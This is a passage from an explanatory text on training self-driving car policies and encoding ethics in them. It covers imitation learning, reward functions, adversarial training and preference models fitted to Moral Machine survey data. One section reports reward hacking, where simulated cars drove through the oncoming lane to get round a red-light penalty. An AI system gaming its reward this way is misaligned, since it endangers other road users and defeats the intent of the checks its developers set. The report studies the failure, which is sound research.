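A policy fitted in this way has learned only from situations that careful human drivers got into. If the car strays a little towards the kerb, it is in a position that the recordings rarely contain. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from anything in the training data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, and a mistake at any step costs at most 1. Let *ε* be the average probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured in situations that the expert got into. Then

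extra cost compared with the expert ≤ *T*² × *ε*

Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second, an average error of 0.001 gives a limit of 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. The square comes from the worst case. The error probabilities over the 100 steps add up to 0.1, and all of that could fall on the first step, giving the car a one in ten chance of going wrong immediately. If it then never recovers, it incurs a penalty of 1 at each of the 100 steps, so the expected total penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. A test on the expert's recordings would still measure an error of only one in a thousand, because the expert never got into the situations that followed the mistake.

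The remedy is to train the policy on situations that its own driving leads to. Ross and colleagues do this with a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers let the current policy drive, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. If the error is still 0.001, but now measured in the policy's own situations, the limit falls to *T* × *ε* = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of what it was.

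That figure assumes that the expert can easily recover from any single mistake, which is often untrue in a conflict. The limit is *u* × *T* × *ε*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When a car strays towards the kerb on an empty road, the expert steers back and *u* is about 1. When a child runs out 25 metres ahead and the car goes a second without braking, no driver can undo the mistake. If one mistake can add 50, the limit is 5 instead of 0.1. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that *u* can be as large as *T* in the worst case, and their method is then not guaranteed to improve on plain copying.

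The method also requires letting an imperfect policy drive. Ross and colleagues tried it in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where crashes hurt nobody. On a public road, a safety driver can intervene, but a cyclist in the next lane shares the risk without having agreed to it. A simulator puts nobody at risk, but the policy then learns from simulated people, who may not behave like real ones.

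### Causal confusion

Imitation can also fail because the policy copies the right action for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the camera that records the road also records the dashboard. A policy can then predict braking very accurately from the light while ignoring the pedestrian the driver braked for. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy, seeing no light, does not brake. If the developers cover the dashboard, the policy receives less information but drives better, because it has to learn from the road.

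Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) met the same problem at Waymo with ChauffeurNet, a driving network that takes the car's recent motion as one of its inputs. They warn that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. It would appear to obey the sign in the recordings, where the human driver has always begun to slow, but would drive past it when controlling the car itself. They therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to rely on other inputs to decide when to stop.

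Naumann and colleagues left past motion out of their model for much the same reason. But they still gave the model the car's current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and acceleration alone shows whether a driver has begun to brake.

Causal confusion matters for ethics because a policy can match a considerate driver on every recording by responding to a clue that accompanies people, without having learned to respond to the people themselves. The difference shows up only when a person appears without the clue or the clue appears without a person, as may happen in a novel conflict.

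### Two Waymo experiments that went beyond copying

Bansal and colleagues started with 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days at the wheel. They simplified the task by giving the network a drawing of the scene from above, with other road users as boxes, instead of camera images. When the network was trained only to copy the examples, the car still got stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street, or hit it, although there was room to pass.

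"ChauffeurNet" added synthetic examples of bad driving to the training data. The researchers took recorded drives, shifted the car's position by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the human driver had gone. They discarded paths that bent too sharply to drive, but kept those that ran into other vehicles or off the road, because the recordings contained no real collisions. They also added penalties, including one for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another object, so that the network would learn to avoid these outcomes instead of copying them. Each synthetic example counted a tenth as much as a real one, to prevent the car from learning to swerve habitually. The trained system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

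Four years later, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road, and the policy learned the rest of its driving style through imitation. They cut the recordings into ten-second scenes and ranked them by difficulty, using a separate model trained to estimate how likely an existing Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in each one. They ran four kinds of policy in simulation and counted a failure whenever the car touched something or left the road. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes.

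| Policy | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation policies. Across all scenes, it did no better than that policy and made less progress. A daily rider would notice the lost progress, while the gain in safety goes mainly to the few people who meet the car in a dangerous situation.

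The kind of failure also changed. The researchers classified a sample of 40 failures from each policy. In seven of the combined policy's failures, the car strayed into another lane and caused a collision, which happened in none of the better imitation policy's. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, a vehicle replayed from the recordings ran into the car, so some of those collisions might not happen in real traffic.

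The experiment also provides evidence on the programmers' disagreement. When Lu and colleagues trained the plain imitation policy on the whole range of scenes, it failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes and 4.35% of all scenes. Training on the hardest tenth lowered both figures, to 5.79% and 3.64%. Training on only the hardest hundredth lowered the failure rate in the hardest scenes to 7.66% but raised the rate across all scenes to 6.85%. In this case, a moderate emphasis on dangerous scenes did not make driving in general worse, but an extreme emphasis did. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller training sets also came from a different period. The programmers also disagreed about unavoidable crashes, whereas these crashes were avoidable, since human drivers had got through the same streets.

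### Whether more driving helps in rare conflicts

Companies now have much more driving data than ChauffeurNet was trained on, and they can measure how much each additional hour improves a model. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 4 million driving examples, about 30,000 hours, collected with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They measured the average distance between each model's planned path and the path the human driver took. This distance was proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data reduced it by about 12%.

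Naumann and colleagues found that adding more driving data improved predictions less and less. They estimated that after 8,192 hours, their smaller model would need about 4,000 more hours to predict the car's position three seconds ahead 1% more accurately. A 3% improvement would take 29,000 hours and a 5% improvement 273,000, and they warn that such estimates tend to be optimistic. A larger model needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's accuracy, so part of the limit came from the smaller model.

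Of NVIDIA's recordings, 91.8% showed a car keeping its lane, 5.2% a turn and 3% a lane change. As the researchers increased the data from 16 hours to 8,192, accuracy improved most for keeping the lane and more slowly for changing it. At the end, the smaller model's error was 0.88 metres when keeping the lane, 1.54 when changing it and 1.73 when turning. The last doubling of the data reduced these errors by 2.5%, 2.5% and 3.5% respectively, so the gap was not widening by then. However, even lane changes are far more common than a child running out in front of a closely followed car.

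Better agreement with recordings does not guarantee better driving. Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a simulator on two quiet highway routes and measured how far each car got before it left the road. The distance increased until the training data reached 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre as they added more. Zheng and colleagues scored their cars in 100 simulated scenes. Safety rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Compliance with traffic rules improved unsteadily, which they attribute partly to causal confusion.

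Baniodeh and colleagues report the opposite for Waymo, whose models failed less often in simulation as model size, data and computing power increased together. They attribute the difference to a more controlled comparison, in which only scale varied. But they counted a scene as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it travelled much more or less far than the human driver. This measure combines crashes with hesitation, so readers cannot tell from the published curve whether crashes fell as fast as hesitation did.

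None of the three studies directly measures whether models get better at handling rare conflicts as fast as they get better at ordinary driving. The best evidence is that they improve faster on rare conflicts when developers seek out examples of them. Zheng and colleagues increased the share of two types of scene that their model handled badly, both involving side roads, in a training set kept at 2 million examples. For one type, the number of examples rose from 643 to 2,569 and the average error fell from 0.79 metres to 0.59. For the other, the number rose from 4,972 to 21,836 and the error fell from 0.79 metres to 0.53. They give results only for these two types, so it is unknown whether the model got worse at the scenes that were replaced.

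*OpenLongTail* (2026) takes the idea further by converting ordinary single-camera videos into synthetic multi-camera recordings of rare events. Policies trained on these recordings handled rare events better in simulation, but how much a video helped depended on how closely its source resembled those events. Developers therefore need to know roughly what a particular kind of conflict looks like to prepare a car for it. When a conflict is novel, they lack that knowledge and must rely on whatever carries over from the rest of the data.

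Planners could still improve a lot in rare scenes. Sun and colleagues found that in 65% of 151 difficult scenes, one leading planner introduced a danger that the human driver had avoided, and another did so in 51%. Many of the dangers the two planners introduced would not have led to a crash.

### What a policy can learn about conflicts from human driving

Recordings of real crashes are of limited use for learning what people think a driver should do. They are scarce, and Lu and colleagues caution that human driving in unusual and dangerous situations may also be of poor quality. In the street scene, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers ten metres in 0.7 seconds. If a child appears ten metres ahead and the driver takes a second to react, the car hits the child before the driver touches the brake. The recording shows no decision about whom to protect because the driver had no time to make one.

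With the child 25 metres ahead, the driver still travels 14 metres before braking and hits the child at about 22 km/h. A policy that reproduced this recording would copy the delay and hit the child too, although an automated car could have stopped in time. Crash recordings also capture reflexes more than considered judgements. A driver who swerves towards the cyclist may be doing the opposite of what they would choose after a minute's thought. DAgger partly avoids this problem because an expert labels the situation afterwards and can take as long as necessary, but the labels then depend on the expert's opinion rather than on how people drive.

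Ordinary driving arguably contains much of what a car needs to learn about handling conflicts, which makes crash recordings less important than they might seem. Careful drivers leave room for cyclists, slow down beside parked cars and let other people go first. Recordings of drivers slowing for a ball in the road are also easier to find than recordings of drivers hitting children.

Two results support this view. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data: steering round an obstacle at highway speed and queuing to turn. With 50,000 examples of other driving, the model did worse in the missing scenes than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap had closed. They conclude that the model had combined two skills it learned separately, driving fast and steering round obstacles at low speed. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a car trained only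 by reinforcement learning slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. The policy that also imitated people kept its speed and got through. Nobody had rewarded it for considering the driver behind, but human drivers do this all the time.

Both examples combine familiar parts in a new way, and in both a safe action was available. Caution and courtesy can plausibly carry over to many new conflicts of that kind. They help much less in a dilemma, where yielding to the child endangers the cyclist, and recordings of careful drivers seldom show what they would do in that situation.

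## Setting the reward a policy learns to collect

In a simulator, developers can put a car through as many dilemmas as they like, but they have to decide how bad each outcome is. In reinforcement learning, they do this by writing a reward function. The policy starts by driving more or less at random. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations when it leads to more reward than expected, and less likely when it leads to less. After enough driving, the policy does roughly whatever collects the most reward.

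A driving reward usually includes rewards for progress along the route and penalties for uncomfortable driving, breaking traffic rules and collisions. Without a reward for progress, a policy has little incentive to start driving. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the policy that learned only from penalties drove a much shorter distance than the human driver.

Developers also discount later rewards. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator built at Apple. Each step in the simulator lasts 0.3 seconds and multiplies all later rewards by 0.999, so a reward one minute away counts for 82% of its value. If a car is waiting at a red light with four goals worth 1 point each just beyond it, a ten-second wait reduces the value of those goals by 0.13 points. A two-minute wait reduces it by 1.3 points, which is more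 than the largest penalty for driving through the light. The researchers therefore capped red lights at ten seconds during training. They report that the cars still waited at the much longer lights they occasionally met in tests. This behaviour came from the situations the cars had trained on, since the reward alone would have favoured driving through.

A reward function assigns a score to every possible situation, but the policy learns only from the ones it encounters. If no child ever runs out in the simulator, a penalty for hitting children has no effect on training, and on a real street the car will do whatever the rest of its training favours. Most simulated driving is uneventful, as is most recorded driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80% of their simulated driving and trained on the moments in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

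### The exchange rates in a reward function

Suppose a reward function deducts 1 point for every second of delay and 10,000 for every collision. A collision risk of *p* lowers the reward by 10,000 × *p* points on average, so the policy will accept any risk below 1 in 10,000 to save a second. If a fleet took risks just below that limit a million times, it would save 278 hours and have nearly 100 collisions. Doubling both deductions would not change the policy's behaviour, which depends only on their ratio.

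Developers who find this ratio too low can raise it, but it has to stay finite. If a collision counted infinitely more than delay, the best policy would be to stay parked, since every journey carries some risk. Developers can also add constraints that override the policy in some situations, but any car that drives still accepts some risk to save time.

They also have to decide whether to penalise all collisions equally. In the earlier street scene, a child is 25 metres ahead of the car and a van is close behind. Suppose the car can brake fully or gently, with the invented risks below.

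| | Full braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the van hits the car | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that the car hits the child | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average cost if every collision costs 10,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Average cost if the van's collision costs 1,000 and hitting the child costs 1,000,000 | 500 | 5,020 |

The car brakes gently if hitting the child and being hit by the van carry the same penalty, but brakes fully if the penalties reflect severity. It switches to full braking when the penalty for hitting the child is 96 times the penalty for being hit by the van.

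Developers might also consider who bears the risk. If they rate hitting the child as 80 times worse than the collision with the van, which mainly hurts the car's own passengers, the car brakes gently. If they then count harm to people outside the car double, because the child never agreed to the ride and gains nothing from it, the ratio rises to 160 and the car brakes fully. If they instead count harm to passengers double, which is roughly what von Hugo's promise to put Mercedes owners first would mean, the ratio falls to 40.

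Severity weights have awkward consequences too. A cyclist without a helmet is likely to be hurt worse in a crash, so a car that minimises expected injury would pass closer to cyclists who wear one. To avoid ranking people in this way, a developer may prefer to score all collisions alike. But an equal score is also a moral position, since it treats a dented bumper as being as bad as an injured child, and in the table it leads the car to put the child at risk to spare the bumper. This will rarely matter if the car is good at avoiding collisions, but it does matter when the car can avoid one collision only by risking another, which is the situation the ethical debate is about.

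### Apple's GIGAFLOW experiment

GIGAFLOW trains by self-play, with copies of one small network controlling all the road users in the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training used variations of eight maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, and no human driving data.

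The researchers published every term of the reward. These are the main ones, with the weights they chose for training cars to drive safely.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on the route | +1 |
| Each second of forward driving above 9 km/h | +0.0025 |
| Each step of hard braking or hard cornering | −0.05 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Leaving the road | −3 |
| Collision | −3, and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of the car's own speed |

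By this table's values, a collision at 50 km/h carries a penalty of 4.4 points, about the same as running four red lights. A car that stands still for a second forgoes 0.0025 points, so on these two terms alone it would accept a collision risk of up to about 1 in 1,760 to avoid the wait. An emergency stop from 50 km/h carries a discomfort penalty of about half a point, so it is worth making only if it removes a collision risk of more than about 11%. The total penalty for a collision is higher if it also ends the drive, because the car then loses the points for the goals it had still to reach.

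The collision term applies to vehicles and pedestrians alike. The policy loses 3.7 points for hitting a child at 26 km/h and about 3.2 for being hit from behind by the van while rolling to a stop. The first penalty is about 1.2 times the second, far below the ratio of 96 at which the car in the earlier example would brake fully. The researchers wanted a minimal reward for a simulation-only experiment, but a company that copied it would also copy this weighting of the two collisions.

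Each road user had its own size and randomly chosen reward weights, so that traffic would be varied. For example, the basic collision penalty could be anything from 0 to 3. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. Each car's policy received that car's weights but not the others', so it had to cope with neighbours it could not predict. Because the weights are an input to the policy, developers can also change a car's behaviour without retraining. Lowering its weight on red lights, for example, makes it more likely to run them.

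Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put a policy on the road. Vehicles randomly assigned a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although random pairing would put such a vehicle in only 19% of encounters. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could do little to avoid a careless one. The penalty for leaving the road affected behaviour only up to a weight of about 0.25. Above that, cars all left the road about equally often, presumably because they had little to gain by doing so. The weights determine which trade-offs a policy accepts, but a skilled driver may seldom have to make one.

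This helps to explain why GIGAFLOW's cars crashed so rarely with such small penalties for collisions. In a long test with the safe settings, they drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, but GIGAFLOW's cars had an easier job because every other driver was a copy of the same policy with the same safe settings.

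The tests on outside benchmarks are more informative. On nuPlan, which uses scenes from real drives, the policy scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best specialised system. On the longest routes in CARLA, a simulated city, it scored 92, compared with 83 for the best earlier system when the researchers ran it themselves. In scenes from Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43% of cases, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation.

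The researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to the tests. A fifth of the infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car, and they argue that preventing these would require "drastic overfitting" to that kind of scene. This view is reasonable for a benchmark, but less so for a street with children on the pavement. A car could prevent some of these collisions by driving more slowly near people standing by the kerb. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on how heavily its developers penalise hitting a pedestrian compared with a few seconds of delay.

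The policy learned to handle many conflicts that nobody had scripted. When an accident blocked all but one lane, cars from every lane learned to merge, though only after about 90 million kilometres of practice. Much earlier in training, they had avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. When a vehicle cut in, the car changed lanes to avoid it, and when a tailgater accelerated behind it, the car moved briefly into the oncoming lane. Each of these conflicts had a safe way out, so they don't show how the policy would behave in a dilemma.

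*SPACeR* (2025) raises a different worry, that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. For example, in the Tartu experiment, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that was supposed to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. Two copies of a policy can avoid collisions under this custom, but a human driver on the main road would not expect the car from the side road to pull out.

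A small amount of human driving data may help a self-play policy avoid collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that adding 30 minutes of such data reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8% for a policy trained on 100 maps. Adding three hours reduced it less, to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it the most, to 3.2%.

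### Training against attackers and for the worst outcomes

Dangerous conflicts arise in self-play only when the simulated drivers happen to cause them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that generates them deliberately. An attacker controls another road user in a scene from Waymo's recordings and tries to make the car's total reward as low as possible. It considers several plausible paths and chooses each with a probability proportional to

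exp(−*J* / *τ*)

where *J* is the reward the car would be left with and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. If two paths leave the car with rewards 0.1 apart, the attacker picks the worse one 2.7 times as often at a temperature of 0.1, and hardly more often than the other at a temperature of 5. The car trains against these attacks, the attacker adjusts to the improved car, and the cycle repeats. Cars learned less when the attacker always chose the worst path, probably because it overwhelmed them early in training.

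Cars trained in this way crashed in 15.9% of scenes with ordinary recorded traffic, compared with 20.9% for cars trained on the recordings alone. Three attackers built by other methods caused crashes in 22–27% of scenes, down from 31–37%. Further training with ADV-0 also reduced the crash rates of two existing planners, from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. In dangerous or unusual scenes picked from the real recordings, near misses fell from 89.5% to 63.5%. The improvement is consistent, but all of these rates are still too high for any company to release the car.

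The results against other attackers suggest that the cars learned something more general than how to beat one opponent. But every attacker in these tests only changed the paths of other traffic in a recorded scene, so none could produce a burning vehicle or a flooded underpass. ADV-0 also keeps its attacker's behaviour close to that of ordinary traffic, because an unrestricted attacker would learn to cause absurd crashes that no driver could avoid. That restriction is sensible, but it makes the attacker less likely to try the odd behaviour that a novel conflict may involve.

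ADV-0 comes with a mathematical guarantee, a lower limit on the car's average reward in real traffic:

reward in real traffic ≥ reward against the attacker − [√2 × *γ* / (1 − *γ*)] × *V* × √*D*

Here *V* is the highest total reward the car could expect, and *D* measures how far the attacker departs from ordinary traffic. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, the expression in square brackets is 140. Even if *D* is 0.0001, the formula subtracts 1.4 × *V*, which is more than the car could collect. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the model of ordinary traffic, which may well be false in novel conflicts.

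The reward also limits what adversarial training can fix. The attacker is trained to create situations in which the car loses reward, so training does not steer it towards conflicts with children rather than vans if both carry the same penalty. It is also not trained to elicit behaviour that the reward leaves out, such as frightening a pedestrian without touching them. Adversarial training makes a policy better at avoiding the outcomes its developers chose to penalise, but it does not correct mistakes in the penalties.

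Other researchers work on how the car weighs rare bad outcomes. A policy that maximises average reward treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points exactly like the certain loss of 1 point. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, reject that equivalence. Their system takes 64 candidate paths from an existing planner, predicts how each would turn out in four possible futures, and summarises the predictions as ten scores from worst to best. It then ranks the paths by

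average − *a* × (average − average of the two worst) − *b* × variation between futures

where *a* and *b* determine how cautious the system is. Suppose one path has nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0, while another has ten scores of 0.85. The risky path has the slightly higher average, 0.855. But its two worst scores average only 0.475, so with *a* at 0.5 it drops to 0.665 or lower and the system chooses the steady path.

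Zhao and colleagues changed only how the car chooses among 64 possible paths. This raised the planner's score from 93.1 to 94.2 on NAVSIM, a benchmark on which human drivers score 94.8, and from 48.3 to 51.3 on its successor. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, the score rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The method cannot help if all 64 paths are bad. It guards against the worst fifth of outcomes across four imagined futures, so a 1 in 10,000 risk of hitting someone would hardly affect the choice unless one of those futures included the collision.

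Both methods widen the range of conflicts a car can handle, within the limits of what their generators produce and their predictions cover. A novel conflict may still resemble a generated one closely enough for the training to carry over, but neither study tests that.

### When the reward leaves something out

Sisask and colleagues represented each traffic light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that crossed the line on red. In CARLA, some of the Tartu cars avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line into the junction. This broke two traffic rules and endangered oncoming drivers, but the reward did not count it as crossing on red. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched. GIGAFLOW's cars ran very few red lights although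 their reward appears to have been similar, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Other failures came from rewards the researchers had left out. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so they set no penalty for driving past either. In CARLA, the cars often failed to stop at stop signs. Of 117 such violations, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to, but 14% created a dangerous situation. The reward had no term for courtesy to pedestrians, and the cars stopped for only 39% of people waiting at a crossing. When someone was already walking across, the cars drove through in front of them in 15% of cases.

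Supporters of reward functions can reply that such faults are at least easy to discuss. GIGAFLOW's whole reward fits on one page. A regulator could read it, notice that a child counts about as much as a van, and ask for a different number. Nobody could find the equivalent number in a large set of driving recordings, because it is implicit in millions of small decisions by drivers. Developers can also correct a reward by editing one line, whereas they would have to find or stage new recordings to correct a dataset.

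This advantage depends on the reward being published, and Tesla, for one, has not disclosed its collision penalty. A published reward can also be unclear. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention a penalty for running stop signs in one passage, but their detailed definition covers only red lights, and Sisask and colleagues were unsure which was right. And reading a reward does not reveal everything a policy will do to collect it. The Tartu researchers discovered the trick with the oncoming lane by watching the cars drive.

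Revising a reward also takes more than editing one line. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. But in about 84% of the violations they observed, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, so a carelessly written penalty could teach cars to stop in the middle of the junction. Any new penalty also means retraining the policy or, where the reward weights are inputs, changing their settings, and either change may alter the car's behaviour at every junction.

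Some of what people want from a driver may be too hard to write as a formula. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward cars for giving way at stop lines, but they have not found a general method for detecting when a car has done so, even though a person watching can usually tell. For such cases, they propose adding human driving to the training. Developers can also ask people to judge the car's behaviour and learn the reward from their answers.

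## Training on people's moral judgements

Some researchers propose to teach a car ethics in this way too. They show people pairs of outcomes from dilemma cases, ask which is better, and fit a preference model, a formula that scores every outcome in line with the answers. The car then favours the action whose outcome scores highest, or trains with the scores as its reward.

A widely used preference model takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If outcomes A and B have scores *R*(A) and *R*(B), the model predicts that

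share of people who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*R*(A) − *R*(B)]))

Equal scores mean that people split evenly. If A leads by one point, 73% prefer A, and if A leads by two points, 88% do.

In the dilemma where the child is 10 metres ahead, suppose 73% of respondents would rather the car braked in its lane and hit the child at 26 km/h than swerved into the cyclist, and 73% would rather it hit the cyclist than swerved into oncoming traffic. Scores of 2 for braking, 1 for hitting the cyclist and 0 for entering the oncoming lane fit both results. The model then predicts that 88% would prefer braking to entering the oncoming lane, although nobody compared those two options.

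The scores measure how widely people agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of respondents would rather the car scratched its bumper than dented its door, those outcomes are 4.6 points apart. If 75% would rather it killed one passenger than two pedestrians, those outcomes are 1.1 points apart. A policy that used the scores as its reward would gain more by scratching the bumper instead of denting the door than by killing one passenger instead of two pedestrians. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. If people choose a young patient over an old one nine times out of ten, it does not follow that they value the young patient nine times as much.

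### The Moral Machine survey

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere opened in June 2016. Each question shows a self-driving car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The respondent clicks on the outcome they think the car should choose.

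Each session has 13 questions. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test six contrasts twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving.

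About 490,000 respondents answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference, but differences between countries were larger. The researchers compared 130 countries and found three clusters: Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

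A company that trained its cars on these answers would have to decide whether a car should change its priorities when it crosses a border, and whether the respondents represent their countries, since anyone with an internet connection could take part. Awad and colleagues caution policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers.

### One model for each respondent

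Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey, used 18.3 million of its comparisons to build a system that can decide new dilemmas. They described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many characters of each type it affects and whether they are passengers. For each of 1.3 million respondents, they fitted a weight to every number, so that an outcome's score is the weighted sum. This model, called Thurstone-Mosteller, is closely related to Bradley and Terry's. They averaged the weights across respondents. In a dilemma, the car would score each option with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers intend this only for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

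Averaging respondents' weights gives stronger preferences more influence. For example, one hypothetical respondent assigns −1 to each adult killed and −1.5 to each child, while another assigns −1 and −3. If the car must kill either one child or two adults, the first respondent would sacrifice the child (−1.5 against −2) and the second would sacrifice the adults (−2 against −3). Their votes would tie, but the average weights are −1 and −2.25, so the car kills the adults (−2 against −2.25). The model estimates the strength of a preference partly from how consistently the person answers, so people who answer erratically have less influence.

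Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once there is a single average model, its top-scoring option is a winner under all the common voting rules. Developers therefore don't need to argue about which of these rules to use. But the proof assumes that people's weights have been averaged and doesn't justify averaging them.

The system agreed with a simulated vote in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options each. The votes came from the respondents' fitted models, so the figure shows that averaging the models lost little information, but not that they correctly predicted respondents' real votes on new dilemmas, which are unknown. Respondents made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of weights in each model. In a simulation with invented voters and only ten weights per model, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84% of the time. The researchers acknowledge the problem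 and note that later work predicted individual answers better by using information from other respondents to fit each respondent's model.

Averaging can also give minorities less than proportional influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this for a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. By the paper's formula, if the groups disagree about half of all possible pairs of outcomes, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes. If they disagree about five pairs in six, it wins only 13%, because the groups' opposing weights partly cancel, leaving mostly the majority's preferences. Groups can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Whenever this misreporting settles into a stable outcome of the kind Feffer and colleagues analyse, the majority wins every dispute.

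One alternative is to pick a respondent at random for each dilemma and follow that person's model. The views of a 30% minority would then prevail in 30% of disputes, but the car's priorities would depend on chance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead keeps a separate model for each country in the Moral Machine data and combines their preferences by voting rules that give each a fair share of influence over a long series of decisions. This is an odd kind of fairness for crashes, however, because a person who dies in one crash gains nothing when their side prevails in the next.

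### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head*, written mostly by computer scientists at Stony Brook University, used people's judgements to train a policy by reinforcement learning. In each of its 200 scenarios, braking cannot prevent a collision, and the policy can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Forty numbers describe each scenario, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction. Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics, compared pairs of responses and chose the more ethical one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices supplied 70% of the reward, and fixed safety terms supplied the rest.

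The researchers then compared the policy's choices with the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The two matched in 17 of the 40 scenarios held back for testing (42.5%). Swerving left would hit the fewest pedestrians in half of the full set of 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. When the researchers trained the policy on a hand-written reward alone, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable, because no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%, so it cannot be a single score on the test scenarios.

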